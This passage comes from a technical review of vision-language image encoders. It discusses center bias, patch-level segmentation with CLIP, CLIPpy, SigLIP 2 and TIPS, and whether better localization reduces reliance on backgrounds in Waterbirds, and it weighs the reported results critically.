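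On What'sUp, off-center accuracy rose for 12 of the 17 models, fell for four and stayed the same for one. Chew and colleagues report an average gain of 7.9 points, which matches the average for the first 14 models in their table; the average for all 17 is 7.7. Most of the gain comes from the three EVA-02 models, which improved by 20 to 40 points. The 14 models outside the EVA-02 family gained an average of 2.7 points, and one of them, OpenAI's ViT-B/32, lost 10.1.

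The boxes also lowered accuracy on the center group for 14 of the 17 models. On average, center accuracy fell from 70.1% to 63.2%, while off-center accuracy rose from 33.1% to 40.8%. The gap narrowed from 37.1 to 22.4 points, but almost half of this change came from the drop in center accuracy.

In the SpLiCE example, a red mark around the off-center dog brought "dog" back onto the list of concepts, with a weight of 0.005. But the lowest weight shown for the unmarked picture is 0.007, so "dog" could have had the same weight there without being among the eight concepts shown. "Pets" also appeared after the mark was added, with a weight of 0.026, which is better evidence that the mark changed the embedding.

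On GRID, the boxes lowered average accuracy from 25.5% to 24.6% in the center and from 22.1% to 19.8% in the outer ring, so the gap widened from 3.45 to 4.8 points. The detector may miss such small pictures or mark something in the texture instead, and a red line may cover part of an object only one patch wide. Because the method uses a second model to find the objects, its results are also weak evidence of what CLIP could find by itself.

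### Object position in multimodal chat models

Chatbots that accept images usually pass many patch tokens to their language model instead of a single pooled embedding. If pooling causes center bias, these chatbots may avoid it. In *From Bias to Balance*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested how these chatbots' answers depend on where the relevant part of a picture is.

The test used 10,000 image-caption pairs from LAION. Each picture was placed in a 3 × 3 grid with eight unrelated ones, once in each of the nine cells, which gave 90,000 images. The models had to say whether any of the nine pictures matched the caption.

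| Model | Worst cell | Central cell | Best cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.2% | 69.8% | 77.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 65.9% | 65.9% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 77.6% | 84.4% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 80.0% | 81.7% | 84.2% |

Object position affects all four models, and the two LLaVA models most. None of the four performs best when the object is in the central cell, and for LLaVA-v1.6 that cell is tied for the worst.

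The matching picture is always present, so a model that always outputs "yes" would score 100% in every cell. Differences between cells still show an effect of position, but a higher average may only mean that the model outputs "yes" more readily. This uncertainty applies to the remedy that Zhu and colleagues first proposed, which gives all image tokens the same position in the language model. It raised LLaVA-NeXT's average accuracy from 65% to 96% and nearly removed the differences between cells.

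To find the source of the differences, Zhu and colleagues tested the image encoders separately. They pasted one picture at a time onto a white background, in each of the nine positions, and compared the visual features with the embedding of the picture's caption. The similarity was almost the same in every position. In another test, they covered small regions of the nine-picture images one by one and measured how much the model's output changed. Covering the region with the matching picture changed the output most, wherever that picture was.

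They concluded that the image encoder wasn't responsible and looked for the cause in the language model. In the original version of the paper, they attributed the problem to how the language model encodes token order. In a revised version, they attributed it to causal attention, which lets each token receive information only from earlier tokens.

These findings are compatible with those of Chew and colleagues, because Zhu and colleagues measured the features that enter the language model rather than the pooled embedding. If the patch tokens keep information that pooling loses, these features should stay stable even when the encoder's pooled embedding has a center bias. The white background also contained no competing content. GRID had none either, and position had little effect there.

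The similarity test may not be very sensitive, either. CLIP's training directly adjusts the similarity between its image and text embeddings, but a chatbot's training only requires that the language model can use the visual features. The similarity between those features and a caption may therefore depend only weakly on what the picture shows. Comparing it with the similarity to unrelated captions would show whether the measure distinguishes right from wrong descriptions at all. The covering test doesn't isolate the encoder, because it measures the language model's output.

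Researchers could clarify the role of pooling by comparing two classifiers that use the same encoder on the same photographs of small, off-center objects. One would identify the object from the pooled embedding alone, and the other from all the patch tokens. If only the first became less accurate as objects neared the edge, pooling would be the likely cause.

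## Whether the model can locate the object it names

Recognizing a pot wherever it stands and identifying which pixels belong to it are separate abilities. A network that ignored position could name the pot equally well anywhere in the picture. Ranasinghe and colleagues cite experiments in which vision transformers lost little accuracy when researchers removed their position embeddings. Conversely, a model might trace the outline of a small pot near the edge exactly but label it a bowl.

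The ability to locate an object also matters when the background is misleading. A model that can separate a gull from the forest behind it could, in principle, base its answer on the gull alone.

### Comparing each patch with the text

Zero-shot classification compares the text embedding of each class with one embedding for the whole image. To find out where an object is, researchers make the same comparison for every patch token. *Retrieve and Segment* (2026) sets out the usual steps. With each patch vector x_j and class embedding t_c scaled to length 1, the probability of class c for patch j is:

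$$P_{jc}=\frac{e^{x_j\cdot t_c}}{\sum_{k}e^{x_j\cdot t_k}}$$

The program then enlarges the grid of probabilities to the size of the image and assigns each pixel its most probable class, producing a map called a segmentation. A patch with a similarity of 0.24 to "bird" and 0.27 to "water" is labelled "water". The segmentation is coarse because a ViT-B/16 at 224 pixels has only 14 × 14 patches.

How well this comparison suits a model depends on its pooling. If the model averages its patch tokens, the image's similarity with a text is the average of the patches' similarities, apart from the scaling to length 1:

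$$\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}x_j\Big)\cdot t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}x_j\cdot t$$

Each patch's score is then its contribution to the model's answer. In a model with a [CLS] token, training never compares the patch tokens with text directly, so a poor match between them may be weak evidence of what the tokens contain. For SigLIP 2, which has no [CLS] token, *One Patch to Caption Them All* (2025) follows the model's developers in passing each patch token through the attention-pooling block on its own.

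The standard score is intersection over union (IoU), the measure of overlap that also served to sort the errors on COVAR. For a predicted region A and a true region B, it is:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose a bird covers 20 of 196 patches, and the model labels 30 patches "bird", 15 of them correctly. The two regions together cover 20 + 30 − 15 = 35 patches, so the IoU is 15/35, or 43%. If the model labeled the whole picture "bird", it would find every patch of the bird, but the IoU would be only 20/196, or 10%.

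Mean IoU is the average IoU over all classes, usually including background. If background filled three quarters of a dataset with 20 kinds of object, a program that labeled everything "background" would have an IoU of 75% on that class and 0% on the others. Its mean IoU would be 75/21, or 3.6%.

### Segmentation with class names

Ranasinghe and colleagues, who propose a model called CLIPpy, tested it and other contrastive models this way on three datasets with hand-drawn masks: Pascal VOC (20 classes), COCO (133) and ADE20K (150). None of the models had trained on masks. The table gives their mean IoU. ALIGN is Google's contrastive model with a convolutional encoder, and GroupViT is a transformer designed to merge patches into groups.

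| Model | Training pairs | Pascal VOC | COCO | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI | 400 million | 16.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| CLIP, retrained | 134 million | 18.1% | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| ALIGN, retrained | 134 million | 29.7% | 14.4% | 7.5% |
| GroupViT | 12 million | 41.1% | – | – |
| CLIPpy | 12 million | 50.8% | 23.8% | 13.1% |
| CLIPpy | 134 million | 52.2% | 25.5% | 13.5% |

The retrained CLIP classifies well for the amount of data it was trained on, with 61.4% accuracy on ImageNet, but it locates objects poorly. Its typical error is to give every patch the main object's name, so in a picture of a bird, the sky and the branch are also labeled "bird". This can happen because attention passes information between patches, so a patch of sky can end up with a vector that matches "bird".

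Ranasinghe and colleagues' test measures only whether the patch tokens match the text, so their conclusion that such models retain very little information about where objects are goes too far. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) kept OpenAI's ViT-L/14 unchanged and trained a small network on its patch tokens to predict the masks, reaching a mean IoU of 74.5% on Pascal VOC. The small network also received the pooled embedding, which helps to identify the classes in a picture but is the same for every patch. The two tests differ in other ways, but the network could not have scored that high if the patch tokens held almost no information about location.

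### Segmentation without text

A second test by Ranasinghe and colleagues uses no text. It computes the main directions in which a picture's patch vectors differ (their principal components) and groups the patches by the component they are closest to. It then matches the groups to the true masks and averages the IoU over all objects, whatever their class.

On Pascal VOC, the retrained CLIP scored 38.9% and CLIPpy scored 54.6%, both after training on 134 million pairs. CLIPpy's lead was smaller on the more cluttered pictures in COCO, where it scored 27.2% to CLIP's 21.6%, and ADE20K, where it scored 29.5% to CLIP's 24.2%. Because the matching uses the true masks, these scores measure whether one of the groups fits an object, not whether the model could pick out that group without the masks.

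Some of CLIPpy's ability to group patches came from DINO, the network its image encoder started from. DINO was trained on images alone to give similar outputs for different crops of the same picture. Its published score on this test is 45.9%, and CLIPpy reached 47.5% with 12 million pairs, so contrastive training may have added little on the smaller dataset. The improvement over DINO was larger with 134 million pairs.

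### What each change in CLIPpy contributes

CLIPpy keeps the contrastive loss and the ViT-B/16 design but replaces the [CLS] token with max pooling. Each entry d of the image embedding is the highest value of that entry in any patch:

$$x_d=\max_{j}\,p_{j,d}$$

Suppose an entry responds to feathers, and its value is 0.9 in the 4 of 196 patches that a bird covers and 0 in the rest. Averaging gives 0.02, and max pooling gives 0.9. If the bird covered 40 patches, the average would rise to 0.18, but the maximum would still be 0.9. Max pooling might therefore also weaken the preference for large objects, although CLIPpy's tests don't measure that.

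The suggested reason max pooling works is that training adjusts each entry only at the patch that supplied the maximum, instead of across the whole picture. Training therefore pushes patches of sky less toward "bird". The next table compares three kinds of pooling. All the models started from DINO and Sentence-T5, a text encoder already trained to represent sentences.

| Pooling | ImageNet accuracy, 12 million pairs | Pascal VOC, 12 million | ImageNet accuracy, 134 million pairs | Pascal VOC, 134 million |
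|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] token | 46.0% | 4.0% | 60.2% | 4.1% |
| Average | 44.0% | 11.6% | 60.0% | 17.9% |
| Maximum | 42.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% | 50.1% |

Max pooling gives ImageNet accuracy 3.7 points lower than the [CLS] token does with the smaller dataset, and 1.2 points lower with the larger one. But it raises mean IoU from about 4%, no better than labeling everything "background", to about 50%.

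The row for average pooling is the most informative about the cause, because comparing patches with text matches how that model was trained, so the low scores can't just reflect an unsuitable test. The training loss depends only on the average over patches, and that average can be the same whether the match with "bird" comes from the bird's patches or the sky's.

The starting weights matter too. These models all use max pooling:

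| Image encoder starts from | Text encoder starts from | ImageNet accuracy, 12 million pairs | Pascal VOC, 12 million | ImageNet accuracy, 134 million pairs | Pascal VOC, 134 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Sentence-T5 | 42.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| DINO | Random weights | 34.1% | 44.3% | 55.2% | 46.9% |
| Random weights | Sentence-T5 | 28.9% | 32.9% | 49.4% | 37.3% |
| Random weights | Random weights | 25.6% | 23.5% | 46.4% | 37.1% |
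| ImageNet classifier | Sentence-T5 | 53.3% | 22.5% | 63.6% | 21.7% |

Starting the image encoder from DINO's weights adds 13 to 18 points of mean IoU when the text encoder starts from Sentence-T5. Pooling has a larger effect, since a model with max pooling and random starting weights locates objects better than one with DINO's weights and average pooling. An image encoder pretrained to classify ImageNet gives the highest ImageNet accuracy but locates objects worse than one that started from random weights.

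More training data raised ImageNet accuracy by 17 points for the full CLIPpy model but left mean IoU at about 50%. CLIPpy's scores are up to 3 points higher elsewhere in the paper, so small differences in these tables mean little. The training also cut the pictures into overlapping patches and used a random selection of them, a feature the comparisons leave out.

Max pooling improved a convolutional encoder only marginally, if at all. In crowded scenes, CLIPpy sometimes labels the whole picture with the most prominent object, as CLIP does, and it can miss small objects.

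### Waterbirds with CLIPpy

Ranasinghe and colleagues used the 5,794 test images of Waterbirds to check whether CLIPpy relies less on the background. The table shows accuracy for OpenAI's CLIP, the CLIP they retrained, and CLIPpy.

| | CLIP, OpenAI | CLIP, retrained | CLIPpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 88.3% | 80.2% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 70.1% | 48.1% | 74.9% |
| *Drop for waterbirds* | *18.2 points* | *32.1 points* | *2.0 points* |
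| Landbirds on land | 99.1% | 71.7% | 84.1% |
| Landbirds on water | 90.5% | 38.8% | 80.0% |
| *Drop for landbirds* | *8.6 points* | *32.9 points* | *4.1 points* |

CLIPpy's drops are by far the smallest. Ranasinghe and colleagues report drops of 4 to 8 points for the best methods that train on Waterbirds itself, which CLIPpy never did. Their main results are for the version of CLIPpy trained on only 12 million pairs.

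Although its accuracy drops more, OpenAI's CLIP is still more accurate than CLIPpy in three of the four groups, and it averages 87.0% across all four, compared with 79.0% for CLIPpy. CLIPpy is more accurate only on waterbirds on land, by 4.8 points. Both models do worst on that group, so someone who cares only about worst-group accuracy would choose CLIPpy, though its lead there is much smaller than the difference in drops suggests.

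OpenAI's model also does much better here than in most other tests on Waterbirds, probably in large part because of the class names. Ranasinghe and colleagues averaged the embeddings of long lists of species names, such as "Laysan Albatross" and "House Sparrow", instead of using "landbird" and "waterbird". They report that the results vary substantially with the prompts.

### Whether localization caused the smaller drop

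The classification method favors models that can locate the bird. The program labeled each patch as waterbird, landbird or background. It discarded the background patches, compared the remaining ones with the bird class they had matched, and chose the class with the closer match.

For CLIPpy, this procedure removes much of the background before the decision. If the program correctly marks 30 patches of a gull and discards 166 patches of forest, the forest can affect the answer only through information that attention has already mixed into the gull's patches. Localization then contributes to the result because the procedure uses it. An ordinary zero-shot classifier would instead use CLIPpy's pooled embedding, which might still depend on the background.

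The same procedure may put the retrained CLIP at a disadvantage. Its patch tokens match text poorly, so the program may discard the bird and keep the forest. The model's accuracy on landbirds over water is 38.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two types of bird. Ranasinghe and colleagues applied the procedure to this model as well, but they don't state whether they used it for OpenAI's model. Testing all three models with both the patches and the pooled embedding would separate the effect of the encoder from that of the procedure.

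The two CLIP models also give a reason to doubt that localization is the whole explanation. They match patches to text about equally badly, with OpenAI's model scoring 16.4% on Pascal VOC and the CLIP model retrained on 134 million pairs scoring 18.1%. Yet on Waterbirds, OpenAI's model drops by an average of 13 points, while the retrained CLIP in that test drops by 32. Training data, or a difference in how the team obtained the answers, can therefore change the drop greatly without any improvement in localization.

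The starting weights are another possible cause. DINO was trained on pictures without captions, so its features didn't come from matching words such as "landbird" to whole scenes, and CLIPpy may have kept some of those features after contrastive training. The pooling comparison already includes a model that could test this. It starts from DINO's weights but uses a [CLS] token, and its mean IoU is only 4%. If its accuracy also dropped only a little on Waterbirds, the starting weights would be the more likely cause, while a large drop would suggest the pooling.

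Rubinstein and colleagues provide independent evidence for the general idea. When they used masks from a separate segmentation model to remove the background, CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 96%. A classifier that uses an accurate outline of the bird can therefore avoid most of the errors. CLIPpy's results are consistent with this, but they don't establish that better localization alone makes an encoder robust.

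### Newer encoders with local features

Segmentation systems and chatbots that accept images use patch tokens instead of the pooled embedding, so developers now have a practical reason to improve these tokens. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) notes that the contrastive loss doesn't constrain patch tokens, and several recent encoders are therefore trained with additional losses that do.

SigLIP 2 combines SigLIP's sigmoid loss with three additions. During training, a text decoder reads the patch tokens and learns to write captions, to predict the box around the object that a phrase describes, and to describe the contents of a given box. For the last fifth of training, the encoder must also produce similar embeddings for a small crop and the full picture, and predict the features of patches hidden from it. Tschannen and colleagues report these scores, all from networks trained on top of the encoders:

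| Test | CLIP ViT-L | SigLIP, 400M parameters | SigLIP 2, 400M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC segmentation, mean IoU | 74.5% | 72.0% | 77.1% |
| ADE20K segmentation, mean IoU | 39.0% | 37.6% | 41.8% |
| COCO object detection, average precision | – | 44.3 | 45.2 |
| RefCOCO, correct boxes | 65.2% | 64.7% | 86.4% |

In RefCOCO, the system has to draw a box around the object that a phrase describes, and the box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. A box of the right size can therefore be off to one side by up to a third of its width. SigLIP 2 leads by more than 20 points on RefCOCO, much more than in segmentation or detection. Tschannen and colleagues attribute this to training the model with a decoder on almost the same task. They discard that decoder and train a new one for the test, so the patch tokens themselves must have become more useful.

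These scores measure how much information about location a trained network can extract, not whether a patch of a bird matches the word "bird" without such training. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that even recent encoders such as SigLIP 2 still have difficulty matching patches to words, and that the largest models often do worse than smaller ones.

Their clearest example is TIPS (Maninis, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Google encoder trained with a contrastive loss and the prediction of hidden patches. When Cao and colleagues matched its patches directly to text, the largest TIPS model scored a mean IoU of 2.6% on ADE20K. A smaller model, trained to reproduce the largest model's outputs, scored 20.8%.

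To find the reason, they trained new copies of a medium-sized model to reproduce its outputs. The original scored 6.7% on Pascal VOC, and a copy that started from random weights and saw whole pictures scored 30.8%. A copy that started from the original's own weights stayed at 6.7%. Hiding patches from the copy lowered the gain, which led the team to the loss for hidden patches. In simplified notation, that loss is:

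$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i\,\big(q_i\cdot\log p_i\big)$$

Here q_i is the target for patch i, and p_i is the prediction of the network being trained. A second copy of the network computes q_i from the full picture. The factor m_i is 1 for hidden patches and 0 for visible ones, so visible patches have no target, and their vectors can take any form that helps to reconstruct the hidden patches. Cao and colleagues removed m_i, so every patch has a target. For the largest TIPS model, this raised the score on ADE20K from 3.5% to 17.6% and on Pascal VOC from 29.1% to 37.2%.

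*dinov3.seg* (2026) describes another approach, dino.txt, which freezes the weights of DINOv2, DINO's successor, and trains a text encoder to match it, with a few extra layers on the image side. The image embedding combines the [CLS] token with the average of the patch tokens. Freezing DINOv2 preserves the spatial structure it learned, whereas contrastive training could change CLIPpy's image encoder, which started from DINO.

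Direct comparisons between these scores and CLIPpy's are unreliable. For example, CLIPpy's "background" class on Pascal VOC averages the embeddings of dozens of words, including "carpet", "tree" and "sidewalk", and a different list could change the score considerably.

### Whether the newer encoders rely less on backgrounds

Comparing the TIPS models trained with and without targets for visible patches would be a good way to test CLIPpy's claim about robustness, because the models differ in how well their patches match text but otherwise share a training method. If the model with better localization also had a smaller drop on Waterbirds when classifying from the pooled embedding, the case that localization improves robustness would be much stronger. The published evidence on newer encoders is less direct than this comparison would be.

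Tschannen and colleagues tested SigLIP 2 on ObjectNet, where backgrounds are random. Its ViT-L/16 model scored 83.0%, 5.1 points higher than SigLIP's, while the gain on ImageNet was 2.0 points. This is encouraging, but ObjectNet is only a mild test of misleading backgrounds, and SigLIP 2 also differs from SigLIP in its training data. Agarwal and colleagues also tested SigLIP 2 models on COVAR, their dataset of edited photographs, but replacing the backgrounds may have damaged the objects.

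*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) includes a more relevant test. The paper proposes a way to make CLIP's embeddings less sensitive to backgrounds and compares several correction methods on pairs of vehicle classes from NICO++, a collection of photographs sorted by object and setting. It describes the results with a SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 as consistent with those of a convolutional CLIP model, which gives no sign that SigLIP 2's local features removed the sensitivity to backgrounds. However, the test can't measure how much those features helped, because it compared correction methods and the two encoders differ in design.

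*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports that DINOv2, the original SigLIP and a standard vision transformer did not seem to learn the link between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds. It offers no explanation and leaves the dataset out of its final evaluation. If the observation holds, it is evidence against localization as the main cause of robustness, since the original SigLIP avoided the bias without training for local features.
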